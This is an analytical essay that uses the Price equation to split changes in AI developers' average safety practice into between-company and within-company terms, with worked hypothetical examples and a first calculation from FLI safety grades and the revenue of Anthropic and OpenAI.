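# Selection within and between AI developers: using the Price equation to explain changes in safety practice

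## The Price equation and the question it answers about AI developers

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average trait into parts. George Price, an American chemist, worked it out in London at the end of the 1960s, and biologists have since used it mostly to study how cooperation evolves. It can also be applied to companies, because it requires only a set of units, a measure of the trait for each unit and a record of how much each unit grew.

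Here the companies are AI developers, meaning firms that train and deploy AI models, and the number records how much of some safety practice each firm has. Suppose the industry's average rises over a year. The more careful developers may have taken customers from the less careful ones while no firm changed its habits, or every firm may have kept its customers and tightened its habits. The average could rise by the same amount either way, but someone who wants it to keep rising would have reason to help buyers see which developers are careful in the first case, and to find out what is happening inside the firms in the second.

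The two movements can also oppose each other. Suppose a safety practice slows the growth of whatever adopts it, compared with rivals inside the same developer. For example, a product team that runs six extra weeks of tests ships later than another team at the same company, and may lose users and budget to it. If this happens in every AI company, the practice becomes less common within each one, but it can still become more common in the industry as a whole, as a short calculation shows.

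### Shares, trait values and growth factors

A developer's share, q, is the fraction of the industry it holds. This can be measured by revenue, users or computing power, as long as the shares add up to one. Its trait value, z, is a number that describes its safety practice. A developer starts the period with q and z and ends it with q′ and z′.

The growth factor, w, is the end share divided by the starting share, or w = q′/q. Biologists call it relative fitness. A developer that goes from 20% of the market to 25% has a growth factor of 1.25. One that doubles its sales while the industry's sales triple has a growth factor of about 0.67, so a developer can grow quickly and still lose market share. The industry's average growth factor, weighted by starting share, is always 1 because the end shares also add up to 1.

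Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from these definitions and nothing else. The average trait value is Σqz at the start and Σq′z′ at the end. Write q′ as qw, write z′ as z + Δz, and subtract:

Δz̄ = Σqw(z + Δz) − Σqz

Δz̄ = (Σqwz − Σqz) + ΣqwΔz

The sum Σqwz is the average of w times z, or E(wz). Since the average of w is 1, nothing changes if Σqz becomes E(w)E(z). The bracket is then E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the textbook definition of a covariance, and the result is

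Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is positive when developers with high trait values tended to gain share, and negative when they tended to lose it. The other part, E(wΔz), averages the changes developers made in their own trait values, giving more weight to developers that grew. If a developer doubles its share, its change counts double, because that developer makes up twice as much of the industry at the end of the period as at the start.

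Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave a non-biological example. If a student's chance of completing a course depends on IQ, the students who finish will have a different average IQ from those who enrolled, even if no one's IQ changed. The covariance term accounts for this difference. If the course also changes students' IQs, E(wΔz) accounts for that change.

Price also rewrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is that of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of each developer's growth factor against its trait value, and the variance is that of the trait. Their product equals Cov(w, z) exactly, even when the points lie far from the line. Gardner discusses this at some length because a number of biologists had wrongly taken the equation to assume a straight-line relationship between trait and growth. The slope form shows that the covariance is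 zero if the slope is zero, meaning safer developers grow no faster or slower than others, or if the variance is zero, meaning all developers are equally safe.

Calculating the covariance requires four decisions, which Gardner lists as the unit of selection, the arena, the character and the target. Here the unit is the developer, the arena is the set of developers the analyst counts, the character is the safety practice and the target is growth in share. The equation holds however these decisions are made, but the results depend on them. An analyst who counts five developers and measures share by revenue may well get a different answer from one who counts fifteen and measures share by users.

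### Going inside the developer

So far we have treated each developer as a single unit with one trait value, but a developer's average can itself change for two reasons. Each developer contains variants, which are any units that can grow or shrink relative to others in the same company, such as model versions, projects or ways of working. Some variants carry the safety practice and some don't, and they compete for users, staff and computing power.

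Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, shows that the remedy is to use the equation on itself. Let capital letters stand for a developer (growth factor W, average trait value Z) and small letters for a variant inside it. A variant's growth factor is still its end share of the whole industry divided by its starting share of the whole industry, and W is the average of those factors over the developer's variants. The derivation above then runs again within one developer. The one difference is that the average growth factor there is W and no longer 1, so a W stays on the left-hand side:

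WΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz), taken over the variants of one developer

This WΔZ is the very quantity that the developer-level equation averages. Put it in, and the change for the whole industry has three terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)] + E[E(wΔz)]

Here the outer Cov and E run over developers, and the ones inside the square brackets run over the variants of each developer.

The between-developer term, Cov(W, Z), measures how much the industry's average trait value would have changed if every developer had kept its starting value and only the shares had shifted.

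E[Cov(w, z)] is the within-developer selection term. It measures how some variants gain on others from the same developer, as when a company's users gradually switch from its heavily tested model to a cheaper one that went through fewer tests. This term can be large even if no variant changes.

The revision term, E[E(wΔz)], covers variants that stay in use but change their own trait value, for example when a developer adds a safeguard to a model already on the market or removes one. Biologists call this the transmission term because in biology it measures how offspring differ from their parents.

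The within-developer selection term and the revision term together make up the inside term. Company-level figures are enough to calculate the between-developer term and the inside term, but splitting the inside term requires data on the variants.

The expansion can also go beyond two levels. Frank notes that the division into subgroups is arbitrary and that one can keep expanding the last term until nothing changes in transmission. A developer could therefore be split into divisions, each division into projects, and each project into model versions.

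### Two developers over one period

A hypothetical industry has two developers, A and B, of equal size. Variants either carry a safety practice (z = 1) or don't (z = 0). Safe variants make up 80% of A's use and 20% of B's, so the industry average is 50%.

Over the period, each variant's use multiplies by 1 + 2x − 0.5z, where x is its developer's safe share. The safety practice lowers this multiplier by 0.5z, but only for safe variants. The developer's general record raises it by 2x for all the developer's variants, including the unsafe ones, perhaps because customers trust the company's name. The numbers are made up to show the mechanism, and nobody has estimated them for real AI companies.

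In A, where x is 0.8, safe variants grow by a factor of 2.1 and the others by 2.6. In B, where x is 0.2, the factors are 0.9 and 1.4.

| | A | B | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all use at the start | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Safe share at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth in use, safe variants | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 |
| Growth in use, other variants | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Growth in use, all variants | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
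| Growth factor (W) | 1.257 | 0.743 | 1 |
| Share of all use at the end | 62.9% | 37.1% | 100% |
| Safe share at the end | 76.4% | 13.8% | 53.1% |

The safe share falls from 80% to 76.4% in A and from 20% to 13.8% in B, but rises from 50% to 53.1% across the industry. As the growth rows show, safe variants grow more slowly than the rest within each company, by 0.5 in both. Across the industry they grow faster, 1.86 against 1.64, because four-fifths of them are in A, where both kinds of variant grow faster than in B.

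A's growth factor is 0.257 above the average of 1, and its starting safe share is 0.3 above the average of 0.5. B is below both averages by the same amounts. The product of the two differences is 0.077 for each developer, so the between-developer term is +0.077. For the inside term, A's safe share fell by 0.0364, weighted by 0.5 × 1.257, and B's fell by 0.0615, weighted by 0.5 × 0.743. Each weighted fall is 0.023, so the inside term is −0.046. The two terms sum to +0.031, which is the rise from 50% to 53.1%.

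All of the −0.046 is within-developer selection, since no variant in the example changes. To illustrate the revision term, suppose that B's unsafe use is spread evenly over eight variants, each with a tenth of the company's use, and that B adds the safety practice to one of them on the last day of the period. That variant began with 5% of the industry and had a growth factor of 0.8 (1.4 divided by 1.75), so the revision term is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1, or +0.04. B's safe share now ends at 24.6%, higher than it began, and the industry's at 57.1%. Users still abandoned safe variants at the same rate as before, but B's late decision offset most of the loss, leaving an inside term of −0.006. An observer with only company-level data might therefore conclude that little was happening inside these firms.

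The gain in safety depends on the numbers chosen. If we halve the benefit of a good record, so that growth is 1 + x − 0.5z, A still outgrows B, by 1.4 to 1.1. But the between-developer term shrinks to +0.036, the within-developer term becomes −0.064, and the industry's safe share drops from 50% to 47.2%. The industry becomes safer only if the safer company's growth advantage is big enough to outweigh the fall in safe share inside both companies. We would need data to tell whether real AI developers resemble the first version, the second or neither. It is quite possible that safety practices don't reduce growth, or that customers don't care about a developer's safety record.

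### Simpson's paradox, and a case with bacteria

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern holds in every subgroup but reverses in the total. In the medical example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, yet treated men do worse than untreated men and treated women do worse than untreated women. Both can be true because a total is a weighted average, and the weights can differ between the things being compared. In the example with A and B, the weights shift during the period, since A ends up with 62.9% of the industry.

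*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) describes a laboratory case of the pattern in the worked example. The experiment used two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, engineered to differ in one respect. Cells of the producer strain made a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance. Cells of the other strain had the resistance gene but didn't make the molecule, so they could use what their neighbours released without using their own resources to make it.

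In each of 21 trials, the researchers prepared twelve cultures, ranging from no producers to all producers, and let them grow in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers multiplied faster in every mixture, so producers never gained share. But cultures with more producers grew much larger, and the correlation between a culture's starting proportion of producers and its final size was 0.988. In 19 of the trials, the team then in effect pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures from before and after growth and compared the totals.

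The producers' share had risen every time, by an average of 0.105 (standard deviation 0.011), and the results agreed with the team's calculations from the separate cultures.

Chuang and colleagues then tested whether the gain could accumulate. They diluted a mixture with 10% producers so heavily that each of 288 wells received only two or three founding cells on average. By chance, some wells started with mostly producers and others with none. After the cells grew in the antibiotic, the researchers pooled all the wells, diluted the pool again and repeated the cycle. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the pool.

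The paper reports limits to the effect. If the cultures grow until they stop on their own, good and bad groups end up at similar sizes and the producers lose their advantage. An AI developer that customers prefer, but that can't get more chips to serve them, would be in much the same position. The five-round result also relied on the researchers breaking up the groups and forming new ones each time, and no one does that to companies. The pattern also doesn't appear in every case where bacteria share a resource. The review *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* cites work that found no evidence of it in small colonies of another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern can occur among real competitors, with a sizeable effect, but not how often it occurs elsewhere.

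### From Price to Hamilton

The producers in that experiment illustrate, in simplified form, the problem that first made the equation important. In biology, an altruist gives up some of its own reproductive success to raise that of others. Natural selection should remove such behaviour, yet animals do help one another. For much of the early twentieth century, biologists were content to say that the behaviour was good for the species. By the 1960s that answer looked weak, because selfish individuals in a group of altruists would collect the benefits and leave more offspring than the altruists.

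The British biologist William Hamilton offered a better answer in 1964. Altruism can spread if its cost to the altruist, c, is smaller than the benefit to the recipient, b, multiplied by their relatedness, r. Price found this bleak and, according to Lehtonen in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, set out to check the result because it left so little room for altruism beyond the family. He was an unlikely person to do so. According to Frank, he had worked on uranium analysis for the Manhattan Project and on computer simulations of markets for IBM before he took up evolution in London in 1967, aged 44 and living on savings.

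Price called his two-page 1970 article in *Nature* "a preliminary communication". It includes the covariance and the term for changes in transmission, but it covers only one level and leaves group selection for later papers. Price published the two-level version in 1972. By then Hamilton had already used the 1970 equation to rework his own theory. In a 1975 essay on human social behaviour, Hamilton used the two-level form to separate selection between groups from selection within them.

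That separation mattered because it put the two halves of the altruism problem into one sum. Altruists do worse than non-altruists within any group that contains both, which makes the within-group term negative, but groups with more altruists do better, which makes the between-group term positive. Whether altruism spreads depends on which term is larger in magnitude, and either can be. Hamilton had previously dismissed group selection as too weak to matter. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) quotes his recollections, in which he calls the idea "woolly" in its proponents' hands and describes telephoning Price, some months before Price died in 1975, to say that the extended formula had given him a far better understanding of group selection.

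Biologists still disagree about what Hamilton's change of mind meant. ProSocial World holds that the equation showed his theory of kinship had been a theory of group selection all along. Gardner sees less significance in it, arguing that kinship and group selection are two ways of dividing the same total and that the decades of argument were largely without substance. Gardner's reading is the more useful warning when the equation is applied to companies, because a between-developer term is also just one way to divide a change.

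Price wanted the equation to be used beyond genetics. In *The Nature of Selection*, a manuscript from about 1971 that was published in 1995, he hoped for a single theory of chemical, sociological and genetic selection. Its opening paragraph, which Frank reprints, includes economic selection among its examples, with "the rise and fall of firms and products". Firms and products are a fair description of developers and variants. Price was planning to move into economics when he died.

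### A description of change that has already happened

The equation follows from definitions, so it holds for any data and predicts nothing. Calculating the between-developer term requires each developer's share at the end of the period, when the change has already happened. Lehtonen calls this generality retrospective, meaning that a model of this kind can't produce a forecast without further assumptions.

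Frank explains why the equation can't be run forward on its own. Using it once gives the new average trait value, but using it again requires the new covariance between growth and trait, which the first use doesn't supply. One can write a further equation for how the covariance changes, but that equation requires the average of w²z, the next requires the average of w³z, and so on without end unless some outside assumption closes the series. A between-developer term of +0.077 for one year is therefore compatible with a negative one the next. In the example with A and B, one could easily calculate another period, but only because the growth rule 1 + 2x − 0.5z supplies the missing numbers, so the forecast would be only as accurate as that rule.

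Researchers still dispute whether an identity like the Price equation can explain anything, and *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) is a recent contribution to that dispute. Price himself made a modest claim for the equation. He wrote in 1970 that recognising the covariance did not help with numerical calculation but helped greatly with reasoning about evolution. We can start to reason this way about AI developers once we have figures for the same companies at two dates, showing how large each company was and how much of the safety practice it had.

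## Choosing the safety trait, the units and the measure of growth

Before collecting those figures, an analyst has to decide which safety practice to record, which units carry it and how to define a unit's growth. Each of these choices can change the size of a term in the partition, and some can change its sign.

### The trait

One option is an expert grade for the whole company, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides for nine developers. The institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The evidence comes from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts use it to give each company letter grades in the domains they know, and FLI converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an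 A, 0 for an F). A company's score in each domain is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, but the domains count equally even though some have more indicators than others. If a reviewer weighs indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four on existential safety makes up 1/24 of the overall score, while each of the ten on information sharing makes up 1/60.

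A grade like this can cover things that no test of a model can measure, such as whether staff feel safe reporting a concern. But it depends heavily on what companies disclose. FLI acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey for the Summer 2026 edition, and answering is one of the 37 indicators. xAI did not answer, which may account for part of the drop in its grade.

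Averaging letter grades is also a problem because it treats the step from F to D as equal to the step from B to A. If three developers of equal size have grades of F, C and B, scored as 0, 2 and 3, and growth factors of 1.1, 0.7 and 1.2, the between-developer term is zero. Scoring the C as 1 would make the term +0.1, and scoring it as 2.5 would make it −0.05, even though the developers rank in the same order in all three cases.

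A test score belongs to a single model, so an analyst can compare variants inside a developer and split the inside term. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few publish results on safety tests. Scores also depend on test conditions. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers tried to break its safeguards.

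The simplest trait is a practice that a developer either followed or didn't, such as letting outside experts test a model before release. If z is 1 for tested models and 0 for the rest, the industry average of z is the share of all use that goes to tested models. Because z has only two values, no choice of scale can reverse the sign of a term.

The analyst still has to define "before release", and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shows why. UK AISI and CAISI, government institutes in Britain and the United States, tested its hacking abilities. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model came out on 16 July 2026, and its weights, the files that let anyone run it, were due by 27 July. The assessment appeared between those dates, so K3 scores 0 if release means public access and 1 if it means publishing the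 weights. The analyst must also define "outside", because testers can have financial or governance ties to the developer, which FLI asks companies about in its latest survey.

Any trait has to mean the same thing at both dates. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores developers on how much they disclose. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI concludes that AI companies grew less transparent, but part of the 18-point fall comes from changes in the scoring and in which companies were scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the index's team had added new indicators and made several others stricter, and that four of the 13 companies were new to the index.

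A change in scoring between the start and end of a period distorts only the inside term, because that term compares two readings of the trait. The between-developer term, Cov(W, Z), requires two readings of each developer's share but only one of the trait, taken at the start. If scorers become ten points harsher on everyone, the inside term falls by ten and the between-developer term doesn't change. FLI's index is the easier of the two to compare over time because it kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two. However, its panel gained a new member, and because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether that reviewer is stricter than the others.

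The trait also shouldn't be a proxy for a developer's size. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before. A developer with more users has more chances to appear in it, so using incident counts as the trait would tend to make large developers look unsafe just because they are large.

### Whether the practice is costly

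In the example, the safe share fell inside A and B because the safety practice was assumed to slow growth. To show that a real practice slows growth, an analyst ideally needs growth records for two versions of a product that differ only in that practice.

Moonshot has published half of this. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release wouldn't advance what hackers can do with AI. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company cut this material from the general data used midway through training and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

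The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of its choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released one solved 81.0%.

Moonshot wanted to reduce hacking ability, so the difference of 9.5 points measures how well the filter worked. It is a commercial cost only to the extent that customers wanted that ability. Some probably did, since Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), that open models help organisations find weaknesses in their own software. But most customers don't buy a model to write exploits, and Moonshot says the filtered version kept its general coding skills.

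Sales figures can't show how the filter affected growth, because Moonshot released only the filtered version. Comparing K3.1 Pro's growth with K3's wouldn't show it either. The newer model had far more reinforcement learning, and its price is 33% lower, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), so it could take most of K3's users even if the filter drove some people away. A proper test would be to offer the filtered and unfiltered versions to similar customers at the same price and compare their growth. A company is unlikely to try this with a model it considers too risky to release, but it could with a milder practice, such as a safety check that slows down each answer.

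If the filter did lose Moonshot customers, the loss might not appear in the within-developer term at all. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved only 33.3% of the same tasks, while V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival developer DeepSeek, solved 85.7%. A customer who wanted the best open model for this work would have no reason to go back to K3 and some reason to try DeepSeek. The loss would then appear in the between-developer term.

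The same figures can show improvement or decline, depending on whether the trait is a practice or a test score. Suppose that K3 went through no such filtering, and that all its users move to K3.1 Pro. If the trait is whether the developer filtered hacking material, Moonshot's average rises from 0 to 1, an improvement. If the trait is the hacking score, the average rises from 33.3% to 81%, and Moonshot's models have become much more dangerous. Both descriptions are correct, because the filter made K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking than it would otherwise have been, while the rest of its training made it far more capable than K3. An analyst studying how developers behave should record the practice, and one studying how much harm their models could do should record the score.

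Not every safety practice puts a developer at a disadvantage. Stanford HAI cites research in which training that improved safety reduced accuracy, which makes a disadvantage plausible in some cases. But customers may value a safer product for its own sake. On one of Moonshot's tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, and most users would presumably pay for that improvement.

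A practice that raises the growth of the variants that have it creates no conflict between the levels. If the practice in A and B raises growth by 0.5 instead of lowering it, each variant's use multiplies by 1 + 2x + 0.5z. The safe share then rises inside both companies, from 80% to 82.7% in A and from 20% to 25.3% in B. The between-developer term is +0.100, the within-developer selection term is +0.036, and the industry's safe share rises from 50% to 63.6%. The equation describes this case just as well, but the safe share would rise even without competition between companies.

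### Variants and their ancestors

The analyst must next choose what to count as a variant. Model versions are the obvious candidates because developers announce them and testers can score them. A project can also be a variant if the analyst knows its budget or staff, and a working practice can be one if there is a record of how many releases followed it. In each case, the variants' shares must add up to the developer's total. Outsiders can rarely calculate these shares because few companies publish how much use each model gets.

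A new variant, such as a model launched in the middle of the year, has no growth factor because its starting share was zero. The analyst has to either add a separate term for arrivals or name an older variant as the new one's ancestor and count the new variant's share towards the ancestor's growth.

One rule is to trace a new model back to the model it was trained from. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so K3 would be the ancestor. But the Korean forum post points out that Moonshot also changed the data used midway through training, so K3.1 Pro is probably more than K3 with extra reinforcement learning. The other rule is to trace the use of a new model back to whatever the same customers used before.

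The choice of unit affects whether an event counts as selection or revision. For example, a developer whose share of the industry stays constant might have two models. The old model lacks some safety practice (z = 0) and has 90% of the company's use. The new one has the practice (z = 1) and is in a small preview with 10%. By the end of the year, two-thirds of the old model's customers have switched to the new one, so the old model has 30% of the use and the new one has 70%.

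| | Each model is its own ancestor | Use is traced through customers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor, old model's line | 0.33 | 1 |
| Growth factor, new model's line | 7 | 1 |
| Change in trait value, old model's line | 0 | +0.67 |
| Change in trait value, new model's line | 0 | 0 |
| Within-developer selection term | +0.6 | 0 |
| Revision term | 0 | +0.6 |

The safe share rises by 60 percentage points under both rules. Under the first, the new model outcompeted the old one and neither model changed. Under the second, each group of customers kept its share of the company's use, but most of the larger group now uses a safer product.

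The first description fits better if customers compared the models and picked the new one. If the developer moved them to it, no one chose between the models, and revision is the better description. Public data seldom show which happened, so it is safest to fix the rule in advance and report the result under both descriptions.

Neither rule of descent affects the between-developer term as long as ancestors and descendants belong to the same company, but both rules can link products from different companies. If another firm builds a product on the weights of K3.1 Pro, following the training makes the product a descendant of Moonshot's model and counts its growth as Moonshot's. Following customers from one company to another is worse, because all the use that a developer wins from a rival would be counted as the rival's, and competition between companies would disappear from the result. The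 developer-level calculation should therefore assign use to the company that supplies it at each date, and rules of descent should apply only within companies.

### Firms made of people and AI agents

AI developers increasingly contain AI agents as well as people, and an analyst might want to separate the two. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) appears to be the closest published application of the Price equation to this problem. It covers organisations that use AI, not AI developers specifically, and its trait is performance at work, but the mathematics would be the same for a safety practice.

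Harré starts with selection between groups and selection within them, then divides the second part by type of agent and adds two "cross-agent interaction terms". With z for the trait and an average growth factor of 1, the equation reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w_people, z_people)] + E[Cov(w_AI, z_AI)] + E[Cov(w_people, z_AI)] + E[Cov(w_AI, z_people)]

The fourth term is positive if people who gain influence tend to work with high-performing AI agents. The fifth is positive if AI agents whose use increases tend to work with high-performing people.

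The equation has no revision term, so it could only hold if no agent changed its own trait value. That is a serious restriction for software that companies update all the time. The cross-agent terms also don't follow from the identity.

The correct way to divide a covariance by type is a standard result called the law of total covariance. If people make up a fraction p of a firm's agents, then inside that firm

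Cov(w, z) = p Cov(w_people, z_people) + (1 − p) Cov(w_AI, z_AI) + p(1 − p)(w̄_people − w̄_AI)(z̄_people − z̄_AI)

The first two terms measure selection among people and selection among AI agents, each weighted by how common that type is. Harré's version leaves out these weights. The last term measures selection between the types and depends only on their averages. No term multiplies one agent's growth by another agent's trait, because each agent contributes only its own growth and its own trait to the average.

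A firm of four agents shows the error. Two are people, with trait values of 1 and 0 and growth factors of 1.2 and 0.8. The other two are AI agents, with trait values of 1 and 0 and growth factors of 1.4 and 0.6. The firm's average trait value rises by 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65. The law of total covariance gives the same answer. The covariance between trait value and growth factor is 0.1 among the people and 0.2 among the AI agents, and each type makes up half the firm, so they contribute 0.05 and 0.10. The covariance between the types is zero because both have the same average trait value and the same average growth factor.

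Harré's formula for the cross-agent terms weights each pair of a person and an AI agent by how much they work together. The firm's average rises by 0.15 in each of the following cases, but the equation's total depends on these weights. If everyone works equally with everyone else, both cross-agent terms are zero, and the equation gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, twice the true change. If the two high performers work only with each other, and the two low performers do the same, the terms are 0.1 and 0.2 and the total is 0.6. If each high performer works only with a low performer, the terms are negative and the total is zero.

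Harré argues that the cross-agent terms are irreducible because they measure different causal relationships, but a causal relationship is no reason to add a term to an identity. The cross-covariances may still be worth calculating as a way to find possible causes of the within-firm terms. For example, a person who works with a good AI agent might well gain influence as a result, so the cross-covariances could help to explain why some people's growth factors are high.

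The between-type term deserves the most attention at an AI developer. Suppose people and AI agents each run half of a company's projects, and 80% of the projects run by people go through a safety review but only 40% of those run by AI agents do. If the AI agents' share of projects rises to 70%, the share of all projects that go through review falls from 60% to 52%, even though the review rate for each type stays the same.

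Harré also suggests ways to measure the growth of an AI agent, including how often people use it, how much computing power it gets and how frequently the company updates it. The first two can serve as shares, because an agent can have 10% of a company's total use or computing power. Update frequency can serve as a share only if the analyst counts each agent's share of all updates, which would be a poor measure of how widely people use the agent.

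### The measure of growth

The same requirement applies to whole developers. The main candidate measures are revenue, users, tokens, computing power and staff. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects company statements and press reports in a free database.

Revenue shows where customers spend their money, so it suits the question of whether the market rewards safety. It leaves out free use, and it works best for companies that sell little besides AI. Epoch AI has prioritized such companies, citing OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Google sells many other things, and Epoch AI hasn't yet covered Alibaba because too little data is available. Reported figures also differ in what they measure. Some are a recent month's revenue extrapolated over a year, some include only recurring sales, and others are actual revenue for a full year. An analyst who uses one kind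 at the start of the period and another at the end may mistake a change in accounting for growth.

User counts come closer to showing how many people a developer's practices affect. But they leave out most use of a model through products that other businesses build on it, and they count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who works with an AI agent all day. They are also hard to compare across developers. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 reports of usage as of September 2025, of which 24 are counts of active users. Some of these are daily, some weekly and some monthly, and there is no way to convert weekly users into monthly users.

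Tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, would be a better measure of use, and a developer could count them separately for each model. Only four of the 33 reports include token counts. These counts also leave out much of the use of open models, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer knowing, so Moonshot and DeepSeek would look smaller than they are. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers can also increase its share of tokens without gaining users.

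Developers use computing power for research as well as for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five American developers at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two purposes in 2025, and gave a larger part to research in 2024. A developer can therefore gain a larger share of computing power by training models that it hasn't yet sold.

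The uncertainty is large for developers inside bigger companies, because outsiders can't see how Google or Meta divides its chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. If the other four developers are at their central estimates, DeepMind's share of the group could be from 18% to 36%. Uncertainty in the end-of-year figure alone could therefore change its growth factor for the year by a factor of two.

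Staff numbers are easier to find, and You and colleagues list 40. They could be useful for following projects inside a company, but they are a weak measure of a developer's market position. Epoch AI counts only the people in Google's main AI division, but for OpenAI it counts the whole company, including support staff whose equivalents at Google may work in other divisions.

The between-developer term can be positive under one measure of growth and negative under another. Suppose a careful developer with a trait value of 0.8 competes with a less careful one at 0.2. Over a year the careful developer goes from 40% to 50% of revenue but from 20% to 15% of users, perhaps because it has turned to business customers. The between-developer term is +0.06 by revenue, because spending has shifted toward the more careful developer, but −0.03 by users, because use has shifted toward the less careful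 one.

The measure of growth should depend on the harm being studied. The number of users or tokens suits harms that come from using a product, such as bad medical advice. Computing power is better for dangers that could arise inside a developer before any release, such as a powerful model escaping its controls.

The calculation can include only developers with both a trait value and a growth figure. FLI grades nine companies, but Epoch AI's estimates of computing power cover only five of them. The other four are Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, and two of these received failing grades. Leaving out low scorers tends to reduce the variance in the trait, which shrinks the between-developer term even if the link between trait and growth stays the same. FLI also doesn't grade Moonshot, the developer with the most informative comparison of a model with and without a safety practice.

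None of the main public datasets gives each model's share of use:

| Dataset | Level | Period covered | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Developer | Two editions a year; latest has evidence to 3 June 2026 | Grades depend on what companies disclose |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford CRFM) | Developer | 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Indicators and companies changed in 2025 |
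| AILuminate (results in Stanford HAI) | Model | Results in the 2026 report | Ratings fall when testers attack the safeguards |
| AI Incident Database (described by Stanford HAI) | Incident | Launched in 2020 | Counts rise with a developer's size; English-language media dominate |
| AI company data (Epoch AI) | Developer | Staff from at least 2016, revenue from at least 2022 | Figures differ in definition; Alibaba is missing |
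| AI Chip Users explorer (Epoch AI) | Developer | Ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Five American developers only; wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta |

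## A first calculation from public data, 2025 to 2026

The first calculation uses only OpenAI and Anthropic because they are the two developers with both a published safety grade and a reasonably comparable revenue series. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* puts their combined share of revenue among 34 AI start-ups at about 89%. Two companies are too few for any statistical test, but they are enough to run the partition on real figures and see how easily the result changes.

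### Anthropic and OpenAI over one year

The trait is a developer's overall score from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64 and OpenAI scored 2.10. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), they scored 2.66 and 2.28.

The calculation bases each developer's share on annualised revenue. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* puts Anthropic at $5 billion in July 2025 and OpenAI at $13 billion in August 2025. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and OpenAI was at "over $40 billion" in August 2026, which the calculation treats as exactly $40 billion.

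| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, mid-2025 | $5 billion | $13 billion | $18 billion |
| Annualised revenue, mid-2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | $105 billion |
| Share at the start | 27.8% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Share at the end | 61.9% | 38.1% | 100% |
| Growth factor (W) | 2.23 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Score at the start | 2.64 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| Score at the end | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.52 |

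With only two developers, whatever share one gains the other loses, and the covariance shrinks to Anthropic's gain in share multiplied by the gap between the starting scores:

Between-developer term = 0.341 × (2.64 − 2.10) = +0.184

The inside term weights each company's change in score by its share at the end:

Inside term = (0.619 × 0.02) + (0.381 × 0.18) = +0.081

Together they add up to +0.265, the rise in the average from 2.25 to 2.52. That is a little less than one step on FLI's scale, such as from C to C+. About 70% of the rise came from revenue moving to the company with the higher score, and most of the rest came from the improvement in OpenAI's grade.

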